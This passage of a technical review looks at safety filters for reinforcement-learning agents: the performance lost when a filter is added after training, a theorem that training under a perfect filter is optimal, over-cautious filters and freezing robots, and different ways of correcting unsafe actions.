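| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The filter allowed no violations in the first 1,000 episodes, so the agents that then lost it abruptly must have broken the constraint in about 47% of the remaining 4,000. Fading the filter out prevented nearly all of these violations, and the agents' rewards stayed close to those of agents that kept the filter. This is probably because the agents occasionally experienced the result of an unsafe action while the filter still blocked most unsafe actions. But five violations remained after learning, so fading out the filter gave up the guarantee that the agents would obey the constraint.

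Engineers with a finished policy need to add a filter without losing what the policy has learned. They could fine-tune the policy with the filter fully active, or they could tighten the filter gradually, either by applying it more and more often or by starting with loose limits. Gradual tightening might help if the full filter blocks so many successful runs that the policy has little to learn from. The ships still reached the goal in 48% of the constructed encounters, so fine-tuning their policy with the full filter from the start might work.

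Hamilton and colleagues leave to future work a comparison between retraining a finished policy and training one under the filter from the start. They also describe Neural Simplex Architecture, which its developers used to retrain finished policies. When the filter intervenes, this method stores the result of the safe action and an estimate of what the blocked action would have caused. The policy can then learn why the blocked action was unsafe without carrying it out.

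Researchers could continue training the ship study's rule-reward agent under the filter and measure its goal-reaching rate at regular intervals. If the rate rose from 48% to about 86% in far fewer than the three million steps used to train the safe agent, engineers could adapt existing policies instead of replacing them.

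## Is the loss unavoidable in principle?

Part of the loss is unavoidable when a hard constraint rules out the best policies, because no filter or training method can make up the difference. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained under a perfect filter can do as well as the best policy that never breaks the constraint, so the rest of the loss is avoidable under ideal conditions. Their proof does not cover filters added after training, and few practical filters are perfect.

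### Three values in order

The value of a policy in state s is the discounted sum of rewards that it can expect to collect from there. Let V_free(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve, and V_safe(s) the highest value among policies that never break the constraint. Let V_π,ψ(s) be the value of a particular policy π run through a filter ψ that lets only safe actions through. Then

V_free(s) ≥ V_safe(s) ≥ V_π,ψ(s).

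V_safe can't exceed V_free because the policies V_free ranges over include every safe policy. V_π,ψ can't exceed V_safe because a policy and its filter together behave like a single safe policy.

Suppose a robot has to choose between three corridors. The one straight ahead is the quickest but carries a small risk of collision, so the constraint forbids it. Its expected return is 10, even with occasional crashes. A safe corridor 40 degrees to the right has an expected return of 8. Another safe corridor, 20 degrees to the left, is much longer and has an expected return of 5. A policy trained without the constraint goes straight ahead, and a filter that substitutes the closest safe direction sends the robot left. The three values are then 10, 8 and 5.

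The difference V_free − V_safe, here 2 points, is the loss caused by the constraint itself. No amount of training can reduce it, although a looser rule or a more capable vehicle might. It is zero if the best unconstrained policy already obeys the constraint. The difference V_safe − V_π,ψ, here 3 points, is the additional loss from this particular policy and filter. It can arise because the policy is poorly trained or was trained without the filter, or because the filter blocks safe actions.

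These differences are not the losses that experiments measure. G_free is the goal-reaching rate of one trained policy, which may be far from the best possible. The measured constraint loss can therefore be negative, as it was for Selim and colleagues' robots, even though a constraint cannot raise the optimal value. Discounting also makes a late arrival worth less than an early one, so a safe detour can lower a policy's value without lowering its goal-reaching rate.

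In the ship study, the mismatch loss of almost 39 points was avoidable, since the safe agent did not incur it under the same filter. The remaining 4.4 points could be due to the traffic rules, weaknesses in the safe agent or its filter, or chance.

### The perfect filter

Oh and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. They add a set of failure states, such as collisions, and seek the highest-value policy among those with zero probability of ever entering that set. They call this problem a safety-critical Markov decision process.

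A vehicle that has not yet failed may already be unable to avoid failure. The researchers therefore define Ω*, the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the vehicle safe forever. From any state outside Ω*, every policy has some probability of eventually failing. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in Ω*. As before, A_s(s) is the set of safe actions in state s, and ψ(s, a) is the action the vehicle carries out when the policy proposes a.

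A perfect filter meets two conditions in every state in Ω*:

- ψ(s, a) ∈ A_s(s) for every proposed action a, so the vehicle only ever carries out safe actions.
- ψ(s, a) = a for every a in A_s(s), so the filter never changes a safe action.

The definition does not specify which safe action should replace an unsafe one, so the filter in the corridor example can be perfect even though it sends the robot down the worse of the two safe corridors.

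Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered process, proposing action a in state s executes ψ(s, a) and earns the reward r(s, ψ(s, a)).

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem makes three claims about learning in the filtered process:

1. Safe learning: every training run that starts in Ω* stays there, whatever the learning algorithm.
2. Convergence: an algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes, with fixed rules and bounded rewards, also converges on the filtered process.
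3. Optimality: if a policy's value is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then the same policy run through the same filter is safe and has a value within ε of V_safe.

As training brings ε towards zero, the shortfall therefore disappears.

The safety claim follows by induction, because each safe action leads to another state in Ω*. The convergence claim holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process. The learning algorithm receives states, rewards and its own proposed actions as usual, so existing convergence proofs apply if their other conditions, such as trying every action often enough, also hold in the filtered process.

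To prove optimality, let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the best safe policy. The best safe value is the maximum of Q(s, a) over the safe actions. Under the filter, proposing a is worth Q(s, ψ(s, a)), and the policy may propose any action. The proof shows that the two maxima are equal:

max over a in A of Q(s, ψ(s, a)) = max over a in A_s(s) of Q(s, a).

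In the corridor example, the safe actions are worth 8 and 5, so the maximum is 8. Under the filter, proposing to go straight ahead is worth 5, because the robot ends up in the left corridor. The three proposals are worth 5, 8 and 5, so the maximum is still 8. In general, a perfect filter adds no unsafe options and removes no safe ones, so both maxima are taken over the same actions.

This argument covers a single decision and assumes that later states have the same value in both problems. To extend it to whole runs, Oh and colleagues use the Bellman equation, which states that the optimal value of a state is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. The right-hand side of this equation turns any guess at the values into a new guess, which is the same in both problems by the single-decision argument. Each application shrinks the largest difference between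 any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size, where γ is the discount factor, so repeated application converges to the same values from any starting guess. The safety-critical problem and the filtered process therefore have the same optimal values.

Finally, a policy run through the filter produces the same movements and rewards whether one counts the filter as part of the policy or the environment. A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered process is therefore also within ε of V_safe.

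### How far the theorem reaches

Oh and colleagues write that a sufficiently permissive filter "does not degrade asymptotic performance". Their theorem compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, not the best unconstrained one, so it doesn't limit how much the safety constraint itself can reduce performance. If every route to the goal is unsafe, the theorem still holds, even though the best safe policy never reaches the goal.

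The theorem also gives no guarantee for a filter added after training. Oh and colleagues describe the policy as "entirely agnostic to the safety filter" because it needs no information about the filter, but the filter must still be active during training. The straight-ahead policy, which is optimal without a filter, falls 3 points short under a perfect one. The loss can be total, as in the earlier grid example, where the filter blocked only moves that broke its rule. Zhang and colleagues also note that a fixed policy can be suboptimal after filtering.

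Even with the filter active in training, the result holds only in the limit of successful learning, so it does not guarantee the outcome after a fixed number of training steps. Convergence has been proved for methods such as tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state-action pair, but rarely for large neural networks. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning under a filter to future work.

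**Conservative filters.** Suppose the corridor filter can't verify the right-hand corridor and blocks it too. The best return under the filter is then 5, while V_safe is still 8, and no amount of training can recover the difference. The proof still works if the verified actions A_φ(s) replace the safe actions A_s(s), provided that the filter judges only from the current state and always has a verified action available. Let V_verified(s) be the highest value of any policy that uses only verified actions. The ordering becomes

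V_free(s) ≥ V_safe(s) ≥ V_verified(s) ≥ V_π,ψ(s).

Training under a conservative filter can thus bring a policy up to V_verified, but not necessarily to V_safe. The ship filter is conservative because it rejects some safe turns that it cannot verify.

Oh and colleagues recommend the most permissive filter available, but they do not prove how much performance falls as a filter becomes more conservative. Another reason the theorem does not cover learned filters is that they can let unsafe actions through.

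The theorem assumes that the filter has no memory, so its response depends only on the current state and the proposed action. The ship filter's response also depends on its stored mode. Adding the mode to the state would restore the assumption, but the optimality claim would then apply to policies that observe the mode. The ship agent does not observe it, so even the best policy for its 27 observations may fall short of V_verified.

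Some traffic rules require this larger state even without a filter. For example, if a ship must turn within 130 seconds of the start of an encounter, the state must include a timer, because positions and speeds alone don't show when the encounter began.

The environment's rules, including how other agents behave, must stay fixed. The constructed ship encounters meet this condition because the other ship keeps a nearly constant course whatever the agent does, but an opponent that learns or adapts would violate it. Wu and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for games between two robots that both have perfect filters. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, and they show that an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies. The filter leaves a safe policy's actions unchanged, so any gain from switching to another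 safe policy would also be available in the filtered game, where the equilibrium rules it out.

This proof doesn't cover an opponent that may act unsafely. Wu and colleagues tested that case in their symmetric touchdown game, where some opponents had no filter. The strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points against robots trained under the filter, and by 54 to 75 points against robots trained by the other methods. The opponents came from only five training methods, so one trained specifically to beat these robots might do better.

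If a system starts outside Ω*, no policy can guarantee safety, and a filter may have no safe action to choose. When there is none, Zhang and colleagues' filter looks for the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. This is a sensible fallback, but it solves a different problem from the one in the theorem.

### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. In both tasks, the agent drives a small car with two independently powered wheels and must not cross the square wall around the area. In the Goal task, it must also reach a fixed goal without hitting any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns more reward the faster it drives and the more closely it follows a circle.

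The researchers trained agents with soft actor-critic (SAC) under two filters and left each filter on during testing. Both filters use the same kind of learned fallback policy, which tries to keep the car safe. The value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the car can remain safe, and hands control to the fallback policy if not. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car can come to rest safely. Because a stationary car stays safe in these tasks, this check guarantees safety within the simulator.

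For comparison, the team trained agents with ordinary SAC in episodes that ended at the first violation, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO). They ran each method with five random seeds and a budget of 100,000 steps on Goal or 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations during training on either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than SAC or CPO did. On Goal, agents trained under either filter had about the same return as ordinary SAC. CPO had a much lower return within the training budget and caught up only with further training. On Circle, agents trained under the rollout-based filter learned fastest and had the highest return. The value-based filter and ordinary SAC reached similar, lower returns, which CPO matched only after training well beyond the budget. Oh and colleagues plot these returns as learning curves without a table of final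 values, so the sizes of the differences are hard to judge.

The constraint can't have raised the best achievable return in Circle, since V_safe is at most V_free. Ordinary SAC could in principle have learned to drive exactly as the filtered car did, but it did not. The researchers suggest that the filter helped by keeping training away from unproductive crashes.

The Goal task is a fairly easy test of the theorem because, as Oh and colleagues point out, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway. The constraint therefore probably lowers performance only slightly. Oh and colleagues also do not calculate V_safe for either task, so their experiments show that filtered agents matched the alternatives, but not that they reached the best safe value. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this in a task where a point moves along a line. The policy trained under the filter scored within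 1.3 points of the best possible score.

The comparison also leaves out the training needed to build the filters. The safety policy trained for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the task itself required. Oh and colleagues argue that engineers can reuse one filter for many tasks, which would spread this training across them as long as the vehicle and its safety rules stay the same. For the value-based filter, they also tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best combination of return and safety, which favours that filter. No agent had a filter added only after training, so the experiments do not measure a mismatch loss.

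### The dispute over optimality

Oh and colleagues call it a common misconception that safety filtering limits the performance a policy can reach. The works they cite for this view include *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), but that paper makes a narrower claim, which is compatible with the theorem.

Gros and colleagues first consider Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the best. They show that projecting the chosen action onto the safe set generally loses optimality, because the closest safe action may not be the best safe action. In the corridor example, projection sends the robot left although the right-hand corridor has a higher value.

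One remedy is to choose the safe action with the highest estimated value. This gives the best safe policy if the estimates are correct for all safe actions. For them to be correct, the learning algorithm must calculate them using only safe actions at every later step. Training without this restriction may overestimate the value of a safe corridor because it leads to an unsafe shortcut. Engineers therefore can't always fix a trained policy by re-ranking its safe actions.

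Gros and colleagues also study policy gradient methods, which estimate how small changes to the policy would affect its return. They show that this estimate is generally biased if it ignores the projection. For policies that choose actions at random, the corrected estimate is

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · Adv(s, ψ(s, a))].

Here J is the expected return, ∇ is its rate of change with respect to the policy's parameters, and Adv measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. The formula uses the probability of the action the policy *proposed* but the result of the action the vehicle *carried out*. An algorithm does the same when it treats the filter as part of the environment. The 2020 correction and Oh and colleagues' method are therefore the same procedure for random policies. Hamilton and colleagues' docking agents rarely docked when they departed from this procedure by recording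 the corrected action as the policy's own.

Gros and colleagues show that performance can suffer when training does not account for the filter, though they do not investigate by how much. Oh and colleagues show that a policy trained under a perfect filter need not perform any worse.

In practice, an algorithm may never find the best policy available under the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, which Gros co-wrote, proves that the best achievable return is the same whether the algorithm treats projection as part of the environment or of the policy. It says this result offers "limited practical guidance" for continuous states and actions, where algorithms rarely find optimal policies. One obstacle is action aliasing, in which projection maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one. These actions all earn the same return, so the algorithm may get no signal about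 which way to change its proposals.

The paper's experiments include a navigation task in which a point must take the shortest path around obstacles. With the learning algorithm TD3, agents that treated the filter as part of the environment clearly outperformed those that treated it as part of the policy on three of four tasks, including navigation. Several training runs that treated the filter as part of the policy failed to converge. The best achievable return was the same for both approaches, so the difference came from learning and not from the constraint.

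## How much of the loss comes from an over-cautious filter?

In published tests, changing only how cautious a navigation system is has changed its success rate by amounts ranging from less than one percentage point to nearly thirty. The figure for the ships is unknown because Krasowski and Althoff tested only one filter at one setting. The agent trained with that filter lost only about 4 points, so over-caution alone can't explain the 43-point drop when the filter was added after training. Over-caution may still have contributed, because each unnecessary intervention gives a policy trained without the filter another chance to go wrong.

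### Where the caution comes from

The perfect filter in the optimality theorem never blocks a safe action, but a practical filter has to prove safety quickly and from incomplete information.

Suppose a delivery robot 0.8 m long and 0.6 m wide has to drive through a doorway 1.1 m wide. Going straight, it has 25 cm to spare on each side. To keep its check fast, the filter treats the robot as an enclosing circle 1 m in diameter, which leaves 5 cm on each side. The filter must also allow for the worst error in the robot's estimate of its own position, which is 10 cm. That makes the doorway 5 cm too narrow on each side, so the filter blocks it, and the robot has to find another route or fail. If the filter had used only the circle or only the allowance for position error, the robot could have gone through.

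Errors in the model of the robot's motion have the same effect, but the effect grows with time. If the true speed can differ from the commanded speed by 0.1 m/s, the predicted position is uncertain by 10 cm after one second and by 30 cm after three.

A filter also blocks safe actions when it has too few fallback manoeuvres. Many filters accept an action only if a fallback, such as braking to a halt, would still be safe afterwards. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. If straight-line braking is the only fallback, the filter must slow the car once it is within 10 m of a parked van, even if the next lane is empty. At 2.5 m from the van, the highest speed it can allow is 5 m/s.

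The ship filter's search for evasive turns has a similar limit. Each manoeuvre it tries repeats one turning action for one or more 40-second segments, and may then hold the ship's speed or accelerate at one fixed rate until the end. This keeps the search small, because the number of manoeuvres grows only in proportion to their length. But the filter can't verify a safe manoeuvre that accelerates and then eases off, because the search never tries one.

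A filter can be over-cautious because its horizon, or how far ahead it predicts, is too short or too long. If the car has to be able to stop within the horizon, a one-second horizon limits it to 5 m/s with the same brakes. A long horizon makes the filter over-cautious if it has to allow for anything other vehicles might do, because the region they could reach grows with the horizon.

### The region a ship could reach

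The ship filter's emergency check treats the other ship as a point that can accelerate in any direction at up to 0.045 m/s², with a top speed of 10 m/s. The check covers the next 180 seconds. The distances below are this report's own calculations from those limits for a ship now moving at 5 m/s, and do not appear in Krasowski and Althoff's paper.

| What the other ship does for 180 s | Where it ends up |
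|---|---|
| Holds its course and speed | 5 × 180 = 900 m ahead |
| Accelerates straight ahead | 833 m in the first 111 s, then 689 m at 10 m/s, or 1,522 m ahead |
| Accelerates sideways | ½ × 0.045 × 180² = 729 m to the side, and still 900 m ahead |
| Accelerates backwards | 900 − 729 = 171 m ahead |

The possible positions after 180 seconds therefore fill a circle with a radius of 729 m around the expected position, except at the far edge, where the speed limit rules some out. The filter then enlarges this region by the other ship's hull at every heading the ship could have. The region includes positions a real ship couldn't reach, because ships can't slide sideways, but including them doesn't weaken the proof. The circle's radius grows with the square of the horizon, so halving the horizon to 90 seconds would cut the radius to 182 m, but it would also halve the warning time.

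The emergency controller takes over if the agent's ship would enter the predicted region by holding its course and speed, which can happen even when the ships would have passed each other safely. Suppose two ships, each moving at 5 m/s, approach on parallel, opposite courses 700 m apart. The agent's ship is 175 m long, so they would pass four ship lengths apart, well outside the roughly two ship lengths that define a collision course, and no ordinary rule applies. But when they are still 1,800 m apart along their courses, they are 180 seconds from passing, and in that time the other ship could move 729 m sideways, more than the distance between the courses. The emergency controller therefore takes over and turns the agent's ship by 90 degrees.

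The check assumes that the agent's ship will hold its course even if the policy is about to turn away. The agent can therefore avoid the emergency only by steering clear before the check fails, which it can learn to do by training under the filter.

For ordinary encounters, Krasowski and Althoff use a much less cautious forecast, in which the other ship holds its course and speed. They justify this by noting that the traffic rules are based on the assumption that both ships will comply. After 180 seconds, the filter then has to avoid one position, 900 m ahead, with a margin around the hull. With the worst-case forecast, a three-minute avoiding turn would have to end roughly 700 m or more from that position.

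The assumed acceleration matters as much as the horizon. In an emergency, the agent's own ship can accelerate at up to 0.24 m/s², so a limit of 0.045 m/s² would not cover another ship of the same type accelerating that hard. Raising the limit to 0.24 m/s² would put the worst case about 1,750 m ahead and more than 1,400 m to the side. The guarantee would then cover more ships, but the filter would declare more emergencies.

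### The freezing robot problem

The region blocked off around one ship leaves most of the sea free, but in a crowd, the regions around different people can merge until no free path remains. Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this as the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a usable path typically exists.

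Growing uncertainty is the most obvious possible cause of over-caution. If a robot assumes that people walk at a constant velocity with random changes, its forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it predicts. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how the combined forecasts for nearby people can then block every movement the robot could make.

Better forecasts help in sparse crowds, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect forecasts would not keep a robot from freezing in dense ones. If the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk, and scores each of its own paths by length plus a penalty for collisions, other people's paths become moving obstacles. Adding people can only reduce the free space, so in a dense enough crowd no acceptable path remains. Trautman also claims that the lowest possible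 score rises without limit, which is too strong because a room can hold only so many people. The argument holds without that claim, since the robot freezes as soon as the gaps close.

The flaw is assuming that people won't react to the robot. When several people walk shoulder to shoulder, a robot that assumes this has to go around the whole group, even if they would let it through. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

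Trautman and Krause's remedy is to model cooperation. In Trautman's version, the robot forecasts everyone's path jointly, including its own:

p(f_R, f₁, …, f_n | z) ∝ ψ(f_R, f₁, …, f_n) · p(f_R | z_R) · p(f₁ | z₁) ⋯ p(f_n | z_n).

Here f_R is the robot's path, f₁ to f_n are the people's paths, and z stands for the observations so far. The factor ψ lowers the probability of paths that come too close together. For every pair and every moment, it includes a term

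1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. The term is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they are in the same place. The most probable joint forecast is therefore often one in which everybody moves aside a little. The robot follows its own part of that forecast and recalculates as new observations arrive.

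This remedy gives up the worst-case guarantee. A hard filter accepts an action only if the robot can stay safe whatever people do within stated limits, whereas Trautman's robot may enter a gap that stays open only if people make room. The model also makes collisions improbable but doesn't rule them out. Even with α = 0.99, two paths that meet at one moment keep a hundredth of their weight for that moment. If somebody doesn't yield, the observations eventually outweigh the model's assumption of cooperation and the robot steers around them, but there is no proof that it will have enough time or space to do so.

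Trautman tested cooperative planning in 488 runs in a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square metre, the most developed cooperative planner performed about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Too much caution can therefore make a robot less safe, because sudden evasive movements are dangerous. However, neither planner was a learned policy under a hard filter, so the experiment does not measure how much such a filter reduces goal-reaching.

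Learned policies can freeze without any filter. *L2B* (2020) describes crowd-navigation policies trained by deep reinforcement learning that stop or take roundabout routes once congestion is high enough. Its robot can address pedestrians to clear a path, while *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) uses predicted pedestrian movements to mark out a "Potential Freezing Zone". Some of the stalls seen under a filter may therefore come from the policy, and measuring how many requires testing the same policy without the filter.

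The ship filter can assume that other ships will cooperate in ordinary encounters, because traffic rules require it, and switch to worst-case assumptions when a collision threatens. This compromise isn't available for pedestrians, who aren't bound by comparable rules.

### A filter that a second agent adjusts

Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2025), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reduce over-caution by having a second learning agent adjust the filter as the robot drives. The filter they started with, for a wheeled robot with a laser scanner, repeatedly plans a short sequence of movements and carries out only the first. That movement should be as close as possible to the policy's proposal, and the whole plan must keep the robot more than a fixed distance from the nearest obstacle in each of four directions. With several obstacles nearby, the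 filter often finds no plan that meets all these limits.

The dynamic version replaces the distance limits with a cost. It chooses the plan that minimises

deviation from the proposal + control effort + the sum of ω_i / d_i,

where d_i is the distance to obstacle i along the plan and ω_i is the weight given to that obstacle. Equal weights often leave the robot stuck among obstacles, so a supervisor agent sets the four obstacle weights at each step, along with two weights for how closely the filter follows the proposal.

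The supervisor receives a large penalty if the robot crashes or stays still for several steps. Otherwise, its penalty is the distance to the nearest obstacle multiplied by the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions. The same override is therefore penalized more in open space than next to an obstacle. The supervisor has no information about the goal's location.

The guarantee does not stay hard. The filter no longer enforces a minimum distance, and the supervisor can give an obstacle too little weight.

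Dawood and colleagues trained each method for one million steps in three simulated arenas, using three random seeds. The first arena had five pillars, the second had six pillars and six L-shaped walls, and the third had eight of each. The original filter, with hard limits and hand-tuned weights, prevented every collision, but its agent reached the fewest goals in the two harder arenas. An agent without a filter reached the most goals but collided often. The dynamic filter allowed almost no collisions, and its agent reached more goals than the original filter's agent.

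These results are curves recorded during training, without a success rate per trip or a time to the goal. The main measure divides all goals reached by all collisions, and counts zero collisions as one. A method with one collision therefore scores the same as a method with none if both reach the same number of goals, which hides the benefit of a hard guarantee that no collisions will occur.

In the one ablation, which used the easiest arena, the researchers gave the supervisor the goal's location and rewarded it for reaching the goal. Collisions increased and the ratio of goals to collisions fell, which they attribute to slower learning. They did not test learned weights with the hard limits still in place, or fixed weights without those limits, so the low number of goals reached under the original filter may come from its hard limits, its hand-tuned weights or both. The team also ran the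 system on a real robot, where the supervisor raised an obstacle's weight as the robot approached, but they report no success rate.

### Tests that change only the margin

The cleanest way to measure over-caution is to change only one safety setting. *CoSMO* (2026) does this for a robot that keeps different distances from different kinds of object. It increases or decreases the robot's planning distances by 10 cm over 330 simulated episodes, while keeping the distances used to count violations the same. The table shows results for the default set of objects and a set that appears less often.

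| Objects | Change in distance | Goal reached | Robot stuck | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | −10 cm | 13.3% | 40.9% | 11.2% |
| Default | none | 12.7% | 43.6% | 10.3% |
| Default | +10 cm | 11.5% | 47.3% | 10.0% |
| Less frequent | −10 cm | 20.3% | 37.6% | 4.8% |
| Less frequent | none | 20.3% | 36.7% | 4.8% |
| Less frequent | +10 cm | 20.0% | 36.7% | 5.2% |

For the default objects, increasing the margin from the smallest setting to the largest left the robot stuck in about 21 more episodes but reduced its successes by only about six. Most of the additional stalls must have replaced other kinds of failure. The robot failed in at least about 80% of episodes at every setting in the table, so the margin was not its main problem. A robot that usually succeeds could lose more successes to a wider margin.

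The largest effect, almost 29 percentage points, comes from the latent-space planner described earlier, which succeeded most often at an intermediate setting. *A Cross-Environment and Cross-Embodiment Path Planning Framework via a Conditional Diffusion Model* (2025) found the same pattern for a robot arm. Too little caution causes crashes, and too much blocks useful movements. The arm's safety rule only guides its planner, so its best setting is weak evidence of where the best setting for a hard filter lies.

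Removing caution can also lower success. *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation* (2026) tested a system that scores possible paths for safety and efficiency. On the same 300 starts and goals, its success rate fell from 78.3% to 69.0% without the safety term, a loss of 28 successful trips.

A margin can be worth keeping even if it blocks some safe movements. When Yoo and colleagues removed their camera-based filter's allowance for uncertainty about a walking person's velocity, the filter relied on outdated estimates, and a person who changed pace or direction out of view could close in before it reacted. The researchers judge that the allowance is worth its "modest cost in conservatism". Their results also suggest that imperfect sensing was a minor problem in these tests. The teacher filter, which is given the true positions, succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 74.0%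 for the filter that uses only camera images.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' comparison of one-step and ten-step filters does not show how the horizon affects success, because they did not measure goal-reaching.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe a test that could separate over-caution from other causes of failure. They change only the filter and keep the planner, starting positions and goals the same. They count the episodes that reach the goal before any contact, those that stall (end after 60 actions with neither a goal nor a contact), and those in which the filter brakes at least once. To avoid blaming the filter for blocked routes, they count goals and stalls only in the 109 of 150 episodes whose start and goal lie on the same side of an obstacle. If one filter causes more stalls than another without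 preventing more contacts, the extra stalls are due to over-caution.

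## Does it matter how an unsafe action is corrected?

How an unsafe action is corrected can determine whether an agent reaches its goal, even under the same safety rule. When Kim and colleagues' filter picked the permitted turn closest to the policy's proposal instead of any permitted action, their unsafe policy's goal-reaching rate rose from 47% to 69%. No method is best in every case. Choosing the closest safe action seems to suit a policy trained without the filter, but it can hinder an agent that learns with the filter in place.

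### One proposal, four corrections

Suppose a robot can turn at any rate from −40 to 40 degrees per second, with negative rates to the left. In a narrow corridor, its filter can verify only rates from −10 to 10. As before, φ(s, a) = 1 means that action a is verified in state s, A_φ(s) is the set of verified actions, and ψ(s, a) is the action the robot carries out when the policy proposes a.

Action replacement keeps a verified proposal and substitutes something else for an unverified one:

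ψ(s, a) = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and b(s) otherwise.

Here b(s) is either a fallback controller's command or a random draw from A_φ(s). It depends only on the state, so an unsafe proposal does not affect its substitute.

Action projection picks the verified action at the smallest distance from the proposal:

ψ(s, a) = arg min over â in A_φ(s) of ‖â − a‖.

Action masking restricts the choice itself. If the policy chooses from a list, the mask removes the unverified actions and scales up the other probabilities:

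π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / (sum of π(a′ | s) over all a′ in A_φ(s)).

A continuous range has no list to remove actions from. Krasowski and colleagues therefore squeeze the whole range of actions into the verified range:

ψ(s, a) = min A_φ + (a − min A) · (max A_φ − min A_φ) / (max A − min A).

The table shows what the robot would do after an unsafe proposal of 30 and a safe proposal of 4.

| Correction | Policy proposes 30 | Policy proposes 4 |
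|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a fallback that drives straight | 0 | 4 |
| Replacement by a random verified action | anything from −10 to 10 | 4 |
| Projection | 10 | 4 |
| Masking by rescaling | 7.5 | 1 |

Rescaling changes safe proposals too. An agent that trains with the mask can learn to propose 16 to get a turn rate of 4, but a policy trained without the mask would turn at a quarter of the rate it proposed. Rescaling therefore looks like a poor choice for a filter added after training, although Krasowski's team did not test that case.

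### What each method needs

Masking requires the filter to verify actions before the policy chooses one. When the policy chooses from a list of actions, the filter has to check each one, so the work grows in proportion to the number of actions. If it can verify only one or two in the time available, the agent has too few options to learn properly.

For continuous actions, the rescaling formula also requires the full set and the verified set to be boxes with the same centre. If the robot could safely turn at any rate from −10 to 25, the mask would still have to limit it to rates from −10 to 10. The correction method can therefore make a filter exclude actions that its safety check found safe.

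*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) tests continuous masking with safe sets that change from state to state, and notes that most earlier masking used lists of actions. It also cites evidence that masking trains agents more efficiently than penalising unsuitable actions, and scales better to larger numbers of actions.

Replacing an unsafe action requires only one verified action. A fallback controller can supply it with the same amount of computation however many actions exist, so using one is the only feasible method when computing the full set of verified actions takes too long. Choosing a replacement at random usually requires that full set.

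Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions, which may not exist for a list such as "brake", "turn left" and "change lane". The computer must also be able to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes left the problem without a solution, so the filter had to reuse an earlier result or call a fallback controller. They advise against projection unless engineers already have a suitable control barrier function or predictive controller.

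### What the agent learns from a correction

A learning algorithm stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When an unsafe action is corrected, the algorithm can store either the action the policy proposed or the one the robot carried out.

On-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn from the current policy's own choices, need to learn from the action the policy proposed. Off-policy algorithms such as TD3, SAC and DQN (deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action in a list) can learn from actions that another controller chose. With list-based masking, the agent can propose only actions that it will carry out, so the proposed and executed actions are always the same. When DQN uses a mask, it must take the maximum over only the verified actions to estimate the value of the next state.

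The correction also determines which actions the agent tries. Suppose an untrained policy proposes turning rates evenly between −40 and 40, and only those between −10 and 10 are safe. Projection changes the unsafe three quarters to exactly −10 or 10, so the robot spends most of its training turning as hard as the filter allows and rarely drives straight. A fallback controller would replace the same three quarters with a single command. Random replacement and rescaling would both spread the robot's actions evenly between −10 and 10.

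### The gradient problem of projection

Under projection, every proposal from 10 to 40 degrees per second makes the robot turn at 10, an example of the action aliasing described earlier. If the best safe rate is 3, a policy that proposes 30 needs to lower its proposal, but 29 and 31 bring the same return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* analyzes how this affects learning.

TD3 uses a deterministic policy and a critic, a network that estimates the return Q(s, a) of each action. It changes the policy in the direction that the critic rates higher:

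∇J = E[∇π(s) · ∇_a Q(s, a)].

Here ∇π(s) is the effect of the policy's parameters on its proposal, and ∇_a Q is the slope of the critic's estimate. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic gives every proposal from 10 to 40 the same value, so the slope there is zero and the policy does not change.

When an action has several dimensions, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary of the verified set disappears. A robot that proposes an unsafe turning rate and a safe but poor speed can still learn to improve the speed. At a corner where several limits meet, the gradient is lost in more directions.

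Treating the filter as part of the policy moves the problem elsewhere. The critic now rates only executed actions and can learn that 9 is better than 10. But the update has to pass through the filter:

∇π_safe(s) = ∇_a ψ(s, a) · ∇π(s).

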